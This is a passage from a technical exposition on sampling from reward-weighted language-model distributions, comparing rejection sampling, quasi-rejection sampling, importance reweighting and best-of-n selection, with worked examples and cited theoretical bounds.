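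The largest ratio is at least $\exp(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}))$, because the maximum of the log-ratio is at least its average. If the KL divergence is 10 nats, rejection sampling therefore needs at least 22,000 draws per sample on average.

When the judge scores the response, the ratio tends to grow exponentially with length. If a response consists of several independent pairs of tokens, each distributed as in the example, the ratios multiply. Ten pairs require about 5 million draws, and twenty require about 25 trillion.

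Mixtures of models avoid this growth. *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2026) combines $p$ models in a weighted sum whose weights depend on the finished text and never exceed 1. The sum is at most $p$ times the plain average of the models, so if that average is the proposal, $M = p$ is valid at any length and the acceptance rate is $1/p$. A product of models has no such bound. Even a mixture takes substantial compute to sample from, because every candidate needs a pass through all $p$ models.

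A smaller $\beta$ also raises the cost. The table gives the expected number of draws in the four-response example.

| $\beta$ | With the smallest valid $M$ | With $M$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 11.9 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 534 |

The middle column levels off at 20 because the target is by then almost entirely *ad*, which the reference model generates one time in twenty. In general, the limit is one over the reference probability of the highest-reward responses. With $M = 1$ there is no limit, because the weight of even the best response is below 1 and shrinks towards zero.

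Zhao and colleagues encountered both difficulties with a small model that writes children's stories. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws when they restricted the target to stories that a classifier rated more than 99 per cent likely to be toxic. When they instead weighted stories by the classifier's probability raised to the tenth power, which corresponds to $\beta = 0.1$, they had no exact samples.

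### Drawing from a better proposal

The floor applies to draws from the reference model, so an obvious remedy is to draw from a distribution $q$ that is closer to the target. The sampler then accepts $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)}{M\,q(y)},$$

where $M$ must now be at least as large as $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)/q(y)$ for every response. The proof is unchanged, and so is the acceptance rate of $Z/M$.

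The step-wise product from the previous section can serve as $q$. In the example, the ratio is then 0.09 for responses that start with *a* and 0.41 for those that start with *b*. With $M = 0.41$, the sampler accepts 37.6 per cent of draws, compared with at most 21.4 per cent from the reference model, and the output is still exact. With $M = 1$, which is also valid, it accepts 15.4 per cent, the same as the reference model with that $M$, so the better proposal helps only if one can also find a smaller $M$.

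Finding a valid bound $M$ is usually the obstacle. If $q$ is a prompted or fine-tuned model, some response that it almost never produces may have a very large ratio, and nobody can check every string. Shi and colleagues note that a tight, valid $M$ is hard to find for long sequences and that a loose one causes most drafts to be rejected. They avoid needing $M$ by checking drafts token by token and, after a rejection, drawing a replacement from the probability that the draft model left uncovered. This works because their intermediate distribution is a token-level product, whose next-token probabilities are easy to compute. The same method is not practical for the whole-string target, whose next-token probabilities are hard to compute.

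### Quasi-rejection sampling

Quasi-rejection sampling uses an $M$ that may be too small and measures the resulting error. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, which appeared in a journal the following year as *An Approximate Sampler for Energy-based Models with Divergence Diagnostics* (2022). The only change to the algorithm is that a response whose acceptance probability would exceed 1 always passes. The output distribution is

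$$\pi_M(y) = \frac{\min\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y),\; M q(y)\big)}{Z_M},$$

where $Z_M$ is the sum of the numerator over all responses, and the acceptance rate is $Z_M/M$. The total variation distance between $\pi_M$ and the target is at most the target probability of the responses that break the bound. Raising $M$ never increases the distance, which goes to zero as $M$ grows if $q$ can produce everything the target can.

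If the proposal is the reference model, the formula becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\min(w(y), M)/Z_M$. This is the exact target for a different reward, the original one capped at $\beta\log M$. Too small an $M$ therefore has the same effect as ignoring differences between the highest-scoring responses. In the example:

| $M$ | Draws accepted | Probability of *ad* | Distance from target | Upper bound on distance |
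|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 21.4% | 0.234 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.36 | 37.8% | 0.132 | 0.101 | 0.234 |
| 0.18 | 70.6% | 0.071 | 0.163 | 0.234 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.050 | 0.260 | 0.994 |

At $M = 0.02$ the sampler accepts every sample, so it is equivalent to the reference model. At $M = 0.18$ its policy-to-target KL is 0.095 nats, compared with 0.234 for the step-wise product.

For real text nobody can compute these distances exactly, but the formula for $\pi_M$ makes it possible to estimate them. Given $N$ draws from the reference model with weights $w_i$, the averages of $w_i$ and $\min(w_i, M)$ estimate $Z$ and $Z_M$, and

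$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\frac{w_i}{Z} - \frac{\min(w_i, M)}{Z_M}\right|$$

estimates the total variation distance. For another proposal, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)/q(y)$ takes the place of the weight. Samplers based on Markov chains, which repeatedly revise a text, rarely allow such an estimate, because the probability that a chain ends at a given text is usually too hard to compute.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the draws miss the responses that matter. In the example, 60 per cent of batches of ten draws contain no *ad*. At $M = 0.18$, each of these batches gives an estimated distance of zero, while the true value is 0.163. Eikema and colleagues used a million draws in each text experiment, which makes a miss less likely but cannot rule it out.

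Eikema and colleagues tested the trade-off on a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Of the biographies it generated, 1.8 per cent were about scientists and 7.5 per cent about women. The target reweighted the model so that every biography was about a scientist and half were about women. The proposal was a model that earlier researchers had trained to approximate this target, and 69.0 per cent of its biographies were about scientists and 27.3 per cent about women. With an $M$ that accepted one draw in ten, these shares rose to 99.7 and 44.8 per cent, close to the target averages, but the estimated total variation distance from the target distribution was still 0.27. Accepting one draw in a thousand brought the share about women to 49.5 per cent.

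Block and Polyanskiy study the minimum number of draws any method needs to select one whose distribution is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the target. If only the variance of the normalised weights $w(y)/Z$ is known, this number grows roughly in proportion to that variance divided by $\varepsilon$. If only $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is known, it can grow exponentially in the KL divided by $\varepsilon$. These are worst cases over all pairs of distributions, so a particular judge may require far fewer draws. Block and Polyanskiy also show that von Neumann's rule with a truncated bound is essentially optimal. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) builds on their analysis to study best-of-n selection.

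### Dropping M altogether

When the judge returns only 0 or 1, there is an even simpler approximation: draw from a better proposal until a response passes, and output it. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, call this method GUARD. It never outputs an invalid response, but valid ones appear in the proposal's proportions rather than the reference model's. If $q'$ is the output distribution and $A$ the acceptance rate, then $q'(y) = q(y)/A$ for every valid response, and it follows that

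$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|q) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|q') - \log A.$$

The proposal's divergence from the target is therefore the sum of the error that remains after filtering and a term for rejected draws. Reducing this divergence lowers the upper bound on both.

Kim and colleagues sampled 30-token texts containing the string "amazing" from Gemma-2B, a small open model. Plain rejection sampling accepted one draw in 435. After they trained a proposal to reduce $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|q)$, the acceptance rate was 41.6 per cent, with little remaining error. In a second task, which required a happy ending to a story with an unhappy opening, the acceptance rate rose from 0.5 to 30.6 per cent.

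Training the proposal used 800,000 draws in the "amazing" task. The same number of draws from the original model would have yielded about 1,840 exact samples, so the trained proposal reduces the total number of draws only for someone who needs more samples than that.

### Exact samples as ground truth

Even when rejection sampling is too slow for everyday use, it can provide a few hundred or thousand exact samples for checking faster methods. Kim and colleagues used such samples to check prompting, which raised the acceptance rate without training. Checking only that each text contained the word "amazing" would have missed two differences. The word appeared fairly evenly throughout the exact samples but clustered near the start of the prompted model's samples. The prompted model's samples were also more alike, with an average semantic similarity of 0.488, compared with 0.365 for exact samples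 and 0.372 for the trained proposal.

The same comparison works for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Samples from the policy show what it overproduces, but they omit responses it no longer generates. Exact samples from the target include those responses in proportion to their target probability, and the policy's log-probabilities for them show how much it underweights them. Averaging $\log\pi^*(y) - \log\pi(y)$ over the target samples estimates the target-to-policy KL. This also requires $\log Z$, which exact samples help bound from above. Zhao and colleagues used exact target samples to evaluate policies trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and several alternatives.

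Zhao and colleagues also describe a way to obtain exact samples without rejecting any, if the fixed text need not be chosen in advance. The method draws $y$ from the reference model, then draws a text $c$ from the judge given $y$. The pair has probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p(c\mid y)$, so by Bayes' rule $y$ is an exact sample from the posterior given that $c$. They applied this to a task in which a model must fill in the 15 tokens that precede a given 10-token ending. They split each generated text after the 15th token, which gave them one exact sample for each of 2,000 endings. The method doesn't reduce the number of draws needed when the developer specifies a rare verdict, because repeating it until the judge returns that verdict is rejection sampling.

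## Importance reweighting

Rejection sampling discards most draws and needs a bound on the weights. Importance reweighting avoids both by keeping every draw and attaching a weight to it. But its results are exact only in the limit of infinitely many draws, and a batch can miss an important kind of response with no sign that it has.

### Weighted averages

Draw $n$ responses $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ from a proposal $q$ and give each one the importance weight

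$$v(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)}{q(y)}.$$

If the proposal is the reference model, $v(y)$ equals $w(y)$. The average of $v$ under the proposal is $\sum_y q(y)\,v(y) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y) = Z$, so the mean weight of a batch is an unbiased estimate of $Z$ for any batch size. This holds only if $q$ gives nonzero probability to every response the target can produce, a condition Chan and colleagues state explicitly.

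The same argument shows that the average of $v(y)f(y)$ is $Z$ times the target's average of $f$, where $f$ might be the length of a response or a 1 for every response that contains an error. Dividing by the estimate of $Z$ gives the self-normalised average

$$\hat f = \frac{\sum_i v(y_i)\,f(y_i)}{\sum_i v(y_i)}.$$

Any constant factor in the weights cancels, so we don't need to know $Z$. But a ratio of two unbiased estimates is usually biased. With $n = 1$, the weights cancel completely and $\hat f$ is $f(y_1)$, whose expected value is the mean of $f$ under the proposal rather than the target. As $n$ grows, the numerator and denominator each converge, and $\hat f$ converges to the mean under the target.

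How fast depends on how uneven the weights are. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, use the quantity

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[v^2]}{Z^2},$$

which is 1 if the proposal equals the target and larger otherwise. For any $f$ with values between −1 and 1, they prove that the bias of $\hat f$ is at most $12\rho/n$ and its mean squared error at most $4\rho/n$. These bounds are informative only when $n$ is well above $\rho$, because an average of such an $f$ can never be wrong by more than 2 anyway.

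Averaging over many batches removes the noise but leaves the bias. In the four-response example, with batches of ten draws from the reference model, the self-normalised estimate of the probability of *ad* averages 0.177, while the true value is 0.234. This matters when estimating a quantity separately for each of many prompts and then averaging over the prompts. *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function* (Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) reviews this situation. If the bias shrinks as $1/n$, the mean squared error falls as $C^{-2/3}$ under the best division of a total budget of $C$ draws, compared with $C^{-1}$ for unbiased estimates.

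### Drawing one response by weight

To get a response instead of an average, we can draw a batch and pick one member with probability $v(y_i)/\sum_j v(y_j)$. Statisticians call this sampling-importance-resampling, which Deligiannidis and colleagues credit to Rubin (1988). For language models, Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) proposed soft best-of-n in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*. It draws $n$ responses from the reference model and picks one with probability proportional to $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. Since $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ is $w(y)$, soft best-of-n is sampling-importance-resampling with the reference model as the proposal, as Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) point out in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-n, which always picks the response with the highest reward.

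Let $P_n$ be the distribution of the response it returns when every output gets a fresh batch. By symmetry, the chance of returning $y$ is $n$ times the chance that the first draw is $y$ and is then picked:

$$P_n(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n}{w(y) + w(y_2) + \cdots + w(y_n)}\right].$$

For large $n$ the expectation approaches $1/Z$, which gives the target. Verdun and colleagues bound the remaining error by

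$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|P_n) \le \log\left(1 + \frac{\rho - 1}{n}\right) \le \frac{\rho-1}{n}.$$

The proof uses Jensen's inequality twice. First, the average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average, so the expectation above is at least $n/(w(y) + (n-1)Z)$. This means $\pi^*(y)/P_n(y)$ is at most $1 + (w(y)/Z - 1)/n$. Second, the KL divergence is the average, under the target, of the logarithm of this ratio, and that is at most the logarithm of the ratio's average. The average of $w(y)/Z$ under the target is $\rho$.

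The $1/n$ rate requires independent draws and weights with finite variance. Log-likelihood rewards satisfy the second condition automatically if the reference model is the proposal, because every weight then lies between 0 and 1. For the four-response example, $\rho = 1.83$ and the exact figures are:

| Draws per output | Probability of *ad* | Target-to-sampler KL (nats) | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
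| 1 | 0.050 | 0.276 | 0.604 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.122 | 0.347 |
| 10 | 0.177 | 0.011 | 0.080 |
| 100 | 0.227 | 0.0001 | 0.008 |
| Target | 0.234 | 0 | |

The true divergence falls faster than the bound, roughly as $1/n^2$. Deligiannidis and colleagues give a formula for the leading term of the bias which, applied to the probability of a single response, becomes

$$P_n(y) - \pi^*(y) \approx \frac{\pi^*(y)}{n}\left(\rho - \frac{v(y)}{Z}\right).$$

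Each probability is therefore off by an amount of order $1/n$, and since the KL divergence is roughly quadratic in small errors, it is of order $1/n^2$. According to the formula, the sampler underproduces responses whose weight is more than $\rho$ times the average and overproduces the rest. In the example, only *ad* exceeds this threshold, with a weight 4.7 times the average.

At any finite $n$, then, soft best-of-n is biased toward the reference model. Phan and colleagues prove more generally that $P_n$ is never further from the reference model, in $\mathrm{KL}(\cdot\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, than the target is. So if a developer chooses $\beta$ to limit how far the output drifts from the reference model, using too few draws will not push it past that limit.

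The independent Metropolis–Hastings algorithm can produce a more accurate single response from a batch than picking by weight. It starts with the first draw, goes through the others in turn, and switches from the current response $y$ to the next one $y'$ with probability $\min(1, v(y')/v(y))$, then outputs the response it ends on. Deligiannidis and colleagues conclude that this generally has less bias than picking by weight. In the example, each extra draw reduces the algorithm's total variation distance from the target by at least 21 per cent, so 100 draws leave a distance below one in ten billion, compared with about 0.007 for soft best-of-n. For estimating averages, self-normalised weighting is better because its estimates are less noisy in large samples.

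### What a weighted batch is worth

The effective sample size of a batch is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i v(y_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i v(y_i)^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ if all the weights are equal, and $k$ if $k$ of them are equal and the rest are zero. For large $n$ it approaches $n/\rho$. With the reference model as the proposal in the four-response example, the average squared weight is 0.0434 and $Z^2$ is 0.0237, so $\rho = 1.83$. A hundred reference draws are therefore equivalent to about 55 exact samples. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 reduces this to about 14, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it is 5, which is the number of times *ad* turns up in 100 draws.

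The quantity $\rho$ is also the target's average of $\pi^*(y)/q(y)$, so it cannot exceed the largest value of that ratio, which is the expected number of draws per sample for rejection sampling. Agapiou and colleagues note that $\rho$ is also at least $\exp(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|q))$. In the example, $\exp(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|q))$ is 1.32, $\rho$ is 1.83 and the largest ratio is 4.68. The gaps widen quickly with length. For a response made of ten independent pairs of tokens, the three values are about 16, 420 and 5 million, so approximate answers need far fewer draws than exact ones.

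The effective sample size describes only the responses in the batch. Suppose ten reference draws contain *ac* and *bc* five times each, with weights of 0.08 and 0.18. The effective sample size is 8.7, which is high, yet the batch's estimate of the probability of *ad* is zero. If one of the *bc* draws had been *ad* instead, its weight of 0.72 would have reduced the effective sample size to 5.0, even though the batch would no longer miss *ad*. Most batches of ten contain no *ad*, so the effective sample size is usually misleadingly high.

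Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) construct a starker case in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. The proposal is uniform over $N$ outcomes. The target puts slightly more than half its probability on the last outcome and spreads the rest evenly over the others. It takes about $N$ draws to hit the last outcome. Until then, every weight is exactly 1/2, so the effective sample size equals the number of draws even though the batch has missed more than half of the target's probability.

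Other diagnostics computed from the weights have the same problem. A common practice is to estimate the variance of the weighted average and stop sampling when it is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size by which this criterion will very probably have been met, no matter how far apart the two distributions are. In one of their examples, the proposal is 100 tosses of a fair coin and the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout a run of up to a million draws, while the actual error was often much larger. They suggest instead measuring the share of the total weight held by the heaviest draw, averaged over many batches. A small share is necessary for convergence and, they argue, sufficient in many natural cases, though not in their own example with $N$ outcomes.

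One can also estimate $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|q)$ as $\log n$ minus the entropy of the normalised weights. Phan and colleagues prove that, on average, this estimate exceeds the true divergence by less than $\log 2$ (0.69 nats) at any sample size. But the estimate can never exceed $\log n$, so it can be too low by any amount. With a hundred draws, it is at most 4.6 nats, even if the true divergence is 10. For the batch of five *ac* and five *bc*, the estimate is 0.08 nats, and the true value is 0.276.

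### The exponential requirement

Chatterjee and Diaconis's main theorem gives the number of draws that importance reweighting needs. If $\log(\pi^*(y)/q(y))$ is usually close to its average when $y$ comes from the target, then about

$$n \approx \exp(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|q))$$

draws are both necessary and sufficient. The average in question is the KL divergence, so a typical target response is about $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ times as probable under the target as under the proposal. Typical responses together make up nearly all of the target, which means that they make up only about $\exp(-\mathrm{KL})$ of the proposal. With many fewer draws than $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$, the batch will probably contain none of them.

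Self-normalising doesn't help when $n$ is too small. Let $f$ be 1 for responses whose log-ratio is well below the average and 0 for all others. Such responses are rare under the target, so the true average of $f$ is near zero. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the self-normalised estimate is in that case almost certain to be exactly 1. This happens because every response in the batch has $f = 1$, and normalisation makes their weights sum to 1.

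The requirement is severe for text because small differences between the target and the proposal add up across tokens. *The Wasserstein cost of Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that in many settings the KL divergence grows linearly with the dimension of the problem, and for a language model it grows in the same way with the number of tokens. If the target differs from the proposal by an average of 0.05 nats per token, the divergence over 200 tokens is 10 nats, and $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. Over 400 tokens it is 20 nats, and $e^{20}$ is about 485 million.

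Even 22,000 draws is optimistic, since that matches only the average log-ratio. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition. In a sequence of increasingly difficult problems, the relative error of the estimate of $Z$ goes to zero if and only if $\pi^*(y)/q(y)$, for a response $y$ drawn from the target, becomes negligible compared with the number of draws $n$. So $n$ must exceed the ratio for nearly all target responses, including those whose ratio is well above average. If the log-ratios in the 200-token case were normally distributed with mean 10, their variance would have to be 20, because the average of $q(y)/\pi^*(y)$ under the target is 1. Matching a log-ratio one standard deviation above the mean, 14.5 nats, would then take about 1.9 million draws.

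The error does fall as $1/n$, but with a constant of $\rho - 1$, and $\rho$ is at least $\exp(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|q))$. Agapiou and colleagues show that if a problem consists of $d$ independent and identical parts, $\rho$ is the value for one part raised to the power $d$. In the normal case above, $\rho$ is $e^{20}$, about 485 million. With 22,000 draws, the bound on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|P_n)$ is 10 nats, the same as the divergence before any reweighting. Reducing the bound to 0.01 nats takes 48 billion draws. The $1/n$ decline begins only once the batch is large enough to cover the target, and the number of draws needed for that grows at least exponentially with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|q)$.

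Verdun and colleagues reach the same conclusion about length from a simplified model in which tokens are independent and the reward is the average of a score for each token. The number of draws needed grows exponentially with length when selecting among whole responses, but not when selecting each token separately. Avoiding this growth depends on tokens being independent, which they are not in real text, and rewards for single tokens are seldom available. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo is also meant to reduce the number of draws, by resampling partial responses.

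Long responses do not by themselves rule out importance sampling, however. Agapiou and colleagues stress that the difficulty comes from the mismatch between target and proposal, and that extra dimensions do little harm if the evidence barely depends on them. For example, when a judge scores a fixed verdict, the weights lie between 0 and 1, so the average squared weight is at most $Z$ and $\rho$ is at most $1/Z$. If half of the reference model's responses earn the verdict "correct", $\rho$ is at most 2, and 100 draws are worth at least 50 exact samples, regardless of response length.

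### Correcting a trained policy

Since reweighting is cheap when the proposal is close to the target, a policy trained by reinforcement learning towards $\pi^*$ is a natural choice of proposal. The weight of a response is then

$$v(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)}{\pi(y)} = Z\,\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

Computing a response's weight takes one pass through each of the policy, the reference model and the judge. The denominator $\pi(y)$ must be the response's probability under the distribution actually sampled, including any changes the sampler makes, such as lowering the temperature or discarding unlikely tokens. The weight is below $Z$ if the policy produces the response more often than the target distribution would, and above $Z$ if it produces it less often. If training had reached the target, every weight would equal $Z$, as Zhao and colleagues note, so unequal weights prove that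 the policy does not match the target.

The weights can be equal even when the policy is far from the target. A policy that always answers *ad* gives every response in its batch a weight of 0.036, so the effective sample size is perfect, but the reweighted answer is still *ad* every time. The only sign of the problem is that the common weight is less than a quarter of the true $Z$ of 0.154, and for real text nobody knows $Z$ in advance. More generally, reweighting cannot add responses that are missing from the batch. If the policy never produces some set of responses, the weighted batch converges to the target with that set removed, and the mean weight converges to $Z$ times the target probability of all other responses.

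Responses that the policy produces very rarely are nearly as bad. Suppose training has reduced the probability of *ad* to 0.001 and left the other three responses in the same proportions as under the target. The policy-to-target KL, which reinforcement learning minimises, is then 0.260 nats, about the same as the untrained reference model's 0.249. But the policy is a much worse proposal, because *ad* has a weight of 36 and the other responses each have a weight of 0.118. In the long run, 100 draws from the policy are equivalent to 1.8 exact samples, compared with 55 for the reference model. However, *ad* is absent from 90 per cent of batches of 100, and in those batches all the weights are equal, so the calculated effective sample size is 100.

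A policy can improve on its training objective yet become a worse proposal, because training and reweighting depend on different divergences. Training penalizes a policy only slightly for dropping responses. The number of samples that reweighting needs depends on $\pi^*(y)/\pi(y)$ for responses drawn from the target, and this ratio is largest for the dropped responses.

Proposals narrower than the target also slow convergence. Deligiannidis and colleagues consider a normal target and a normal proposal with the same mean but a smaller variance. The weights are then unbounded, and their variance is infinite once the proposal's variance is half the target's or less. The $1/n$ guarantee for soft best-of-n no longer holds. When the proposal has a third of the target's variance, their bound on the typical error of a weighted average shrinks slightly more slowly than $n^{-1/3}$, instead of the usual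 $n^{-1/2}$. Guaranteeing ten times the accuracy then takes at least a thousand times as many draws, instead of a hundred. With a cap on response length, a language model's weights cannot have infinite variance unless the policy gives some target responses zero probability, but they can range over so many orders of magnitude that the practical effect is similar.

Chatterjee and Diaconis mention a partial remedy suggested by Hesterberg, which is to sample from a mixture of distributions. If half of the draws come from the policy and half from the reference model, $q(y)$ is the average of their two probabilities, and no weight can exceed $2w(y)$. Then $\rho$ is at most twice what it would be with the reference model alone, however badly the policy has collapsed. With the policy that almost never answers *ad*, 100 mixed draws are equivalent to about 36 exact samples, up from 1.8. Drawing all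 100 from the reference model gives 55, so including this policy doesn't help. For long responses, the bound on $\rho$ may itself be extremely large, because it is twice the reference model's $\rho$.

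## Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n draws $n$ responses from the reference model and outputs the one the judge scores highest. It needs no bound $M$, normalising constant or $\beta$, and the $n$ draws can run in parallel. However, it does not sample from the target. As $n$ grows, it overshoots the target and approaches always returning the highest-scoring response. Soft best-of-n, which picks one of the $n$ draws with probability proportional to its weight, does converge to the target.

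### Its distribution and its distance from the reference

Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a draw from the reference model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. All $n$ draws score no higher than $y$ with probability $F(y)^n$, and all of them score strictly lower with probability $F^-(y)^n$. If no two responses have the same score, the winner is $y$ exactly when the first event happens and the second does not. The best-of-n distribution is therefore

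$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

In the four-response example, the judge's ranking from worst to best is *bd*, *ac*, *bc*, *ad*, so $F$ takes the values 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. With two draws, the probability of *bc* is $0.95^2 - 0.5^2 = 0.6525$. The last column of the table gives the policy-to-target KL at $\beta = 1$.

| $n$ | *ac* | *ad* | *bc* | *bd* | KL from reference | $\log n - (n-1)/n$ | KL to target |
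|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0.249 |
| 2 | 0.248 | 0.098 | 0.653 | 0.003 | 0.152 | 0.193 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0.062 | 0.185 | 0.752 | 0.000 | 0.506 | 0.636 | 0.143 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.401 | 0.598 | 0.000 | 0.999 | 1.403 | 0.288 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 2.946 | 3.615 | 1.412 |
| Target | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.526 | 0.006 | 0.276 | | 0 |

Best-of-n comes closest to the target at n = 2, where its target-to-policy KL is 0.084 nats, compared with 0.122 for soft best-of-n. At n = 10 it is much further from the target than the soft version, with a KL of 1.25 nats compared with 0.011. It almost never produces *ac* at that point, although *ac* makes up 23 per cent of the target. In the limit of large n it always returns *ad*, which also makes up only 23 per cent of the target.

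The seventh column of the table is a well-known formula for the divergence from the reference model. Suppose the scores are continuous, so that ties never happen. The quantile $u = F(y)$ of a reference draw is then uniform between 0 and 1, and best-of-n multiplies its density by $nu^{n-1}$. This gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)}\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

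Many papers treated this formula as exact for language models too. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound when the set of responses is discrete. Each response then occupies an interval of quantiles whose width is its reference probability, and the KL divergence depends only on the average of $nu^{n-1}$ over each interval. Because $x\log x$ is convex, replacing $nu^{n-1}$ with these averages cannot increase the integral that gives the formula.

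The bound can be very loose. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The gap arises because draws repeat, so once the best answer is almost certain to be among them, drawing more has little effect. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overshoots by at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability that two reference draws are identical. For long, varied responses, this probability is tiny and the formula is nearly exact. For a question such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at about 20 draws from the open model Gemma 9B.

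Because the divergence grows only with $\log n$, moving 10 nats from the reference model takes about 60,000 draws. The opposite divergence grows much faster. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^{(n)})$ by $n - 1 - \log n$, with equality for continuous scores. At $n = 100$ that is 94 nats, compared with 3.6 for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)}\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, because best-of-100 almost never outputs a response from the lower half of the ranking.

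### Only the ranking counts

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the judge's scores, so applying any strictly increasing function to them leaves it unchanged. The target also depends on the size of the differences between scores. In the four-response example, replacing the log-likelihood with the raw probability moved the target almost all the way back to the reference model, but this change has no effect on best-of-n. Doubling every score has the same effect on the target as halving $\beta$, and it also leaves best-of-n unchanged.

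Dividing a response's log-likelihood by its length, a common adjustment, can move a long response above a short one and so change which response best-of-n selects. When the score is instead the log-likelihood of a fixed verdict, dividing by the verdict's length scales every score equally, so the selection stays the same.

With several judges, the weights $\lambda_i$ still matter. Suppose two judges give one response probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and give another 0.3 and 0.4. With equal weights, the products are 0.09 and 0.12, so the second response wins. Doubling the first judge's weight changes the products to 0.081 and 0.036, so the first response wins. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the winner, but applying a nonlinear function to each judge's score before adding the scores can. For instance, adding the raw probabilities gives 1.0 for the first response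 and 0.7 for the second, so the first wins even with equal weights.

Because best-of-$n$ ignores the size of the differences between the judge's scores, it also doesn't adjust how far it moves from the reference model on each prompt. Suppose the judge's log-likelihoods are normally distributed across reference responses, with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats on one prompt and 3 nats on another. At $\beta = 1$, the target is 0.005 nats from the reference model on the first prompt and 4.5 nats on the second. Best-of-10 moves 1.4 nats on both, which is much further than the target on the first prompt and less far on the second. A developer who wants to match the target on every prompt would have to choose a different $n$ for each.

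### When best-of-n matches the target

For continuous scores, best-of-n multiplies the reference density by $nF(y)^{n-1}$ and the target multiplies it by $w(y)/Z$. The two agree if $F(y)^{n-1}$ is proportional to $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for $n \ge 2$ this happens if and only if the scores of reference responses satisfy

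$$\Pr(r \le \ell) = \exp\left(\frac{\ell - b}{\beta(n-1)}\right) \quad \text{for } \ell \le b,$$

where $b$ is the highest possible score. In other words, the distance by which a response falls short of the maximum must follow an exponential distribution with mean $\beta(n-1)$.

A verdict judge meets this condition if the probability $p$ it gives the verdict "correct" is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across reference responses. Then $F(y) = p$, and best-of-2 multiplies the reference density by $2p$. The target at $\beta = 1$ does the same, because it weights each response by $p$ and divides by the average of $p$, which is one half. Best-of-3 likewise matches the target at $\beta = 1/2$, and best-of-11 matches the target at $\beta = 0.1$. The match fails if the probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, as they would for a confident judge.

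Real responses are discrete, but this alone makes little difference. With $d$ equally likely responses whose scores follow the same curve, Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that the policy-to-target KL is approximately $n/(8(n-2)d^2)$ for $n \ge 4$, which is 0.000016 nats for ten draws and 100 possible responses. The shape of the score distribution matters far more. Best-of-n and the target also agree if there are only two possible scores, because they can then differ only in how often they give the higher one, and $\beta$ can be set to match that rate. If a verifier rewards correct answers with 1 and the reference model is right 10 per cent of the time, best-of-2 is right 19 per cent of the time, and so is the target at $\beta \approx 1.34$.

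Best-of-n and the target also agree in a different sense as responses grow longer. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that draws each of $m$ tokens independently from the same distribution. The reward is the log-likelihood under a judge that also treats tokens as independent. The paper compares best-of-n, with $n = \exp(m\delta)$, to the target whose KL from the reference model is $m\delta$. As $m$ grows, the policy-to-target KL per token goes to zero.

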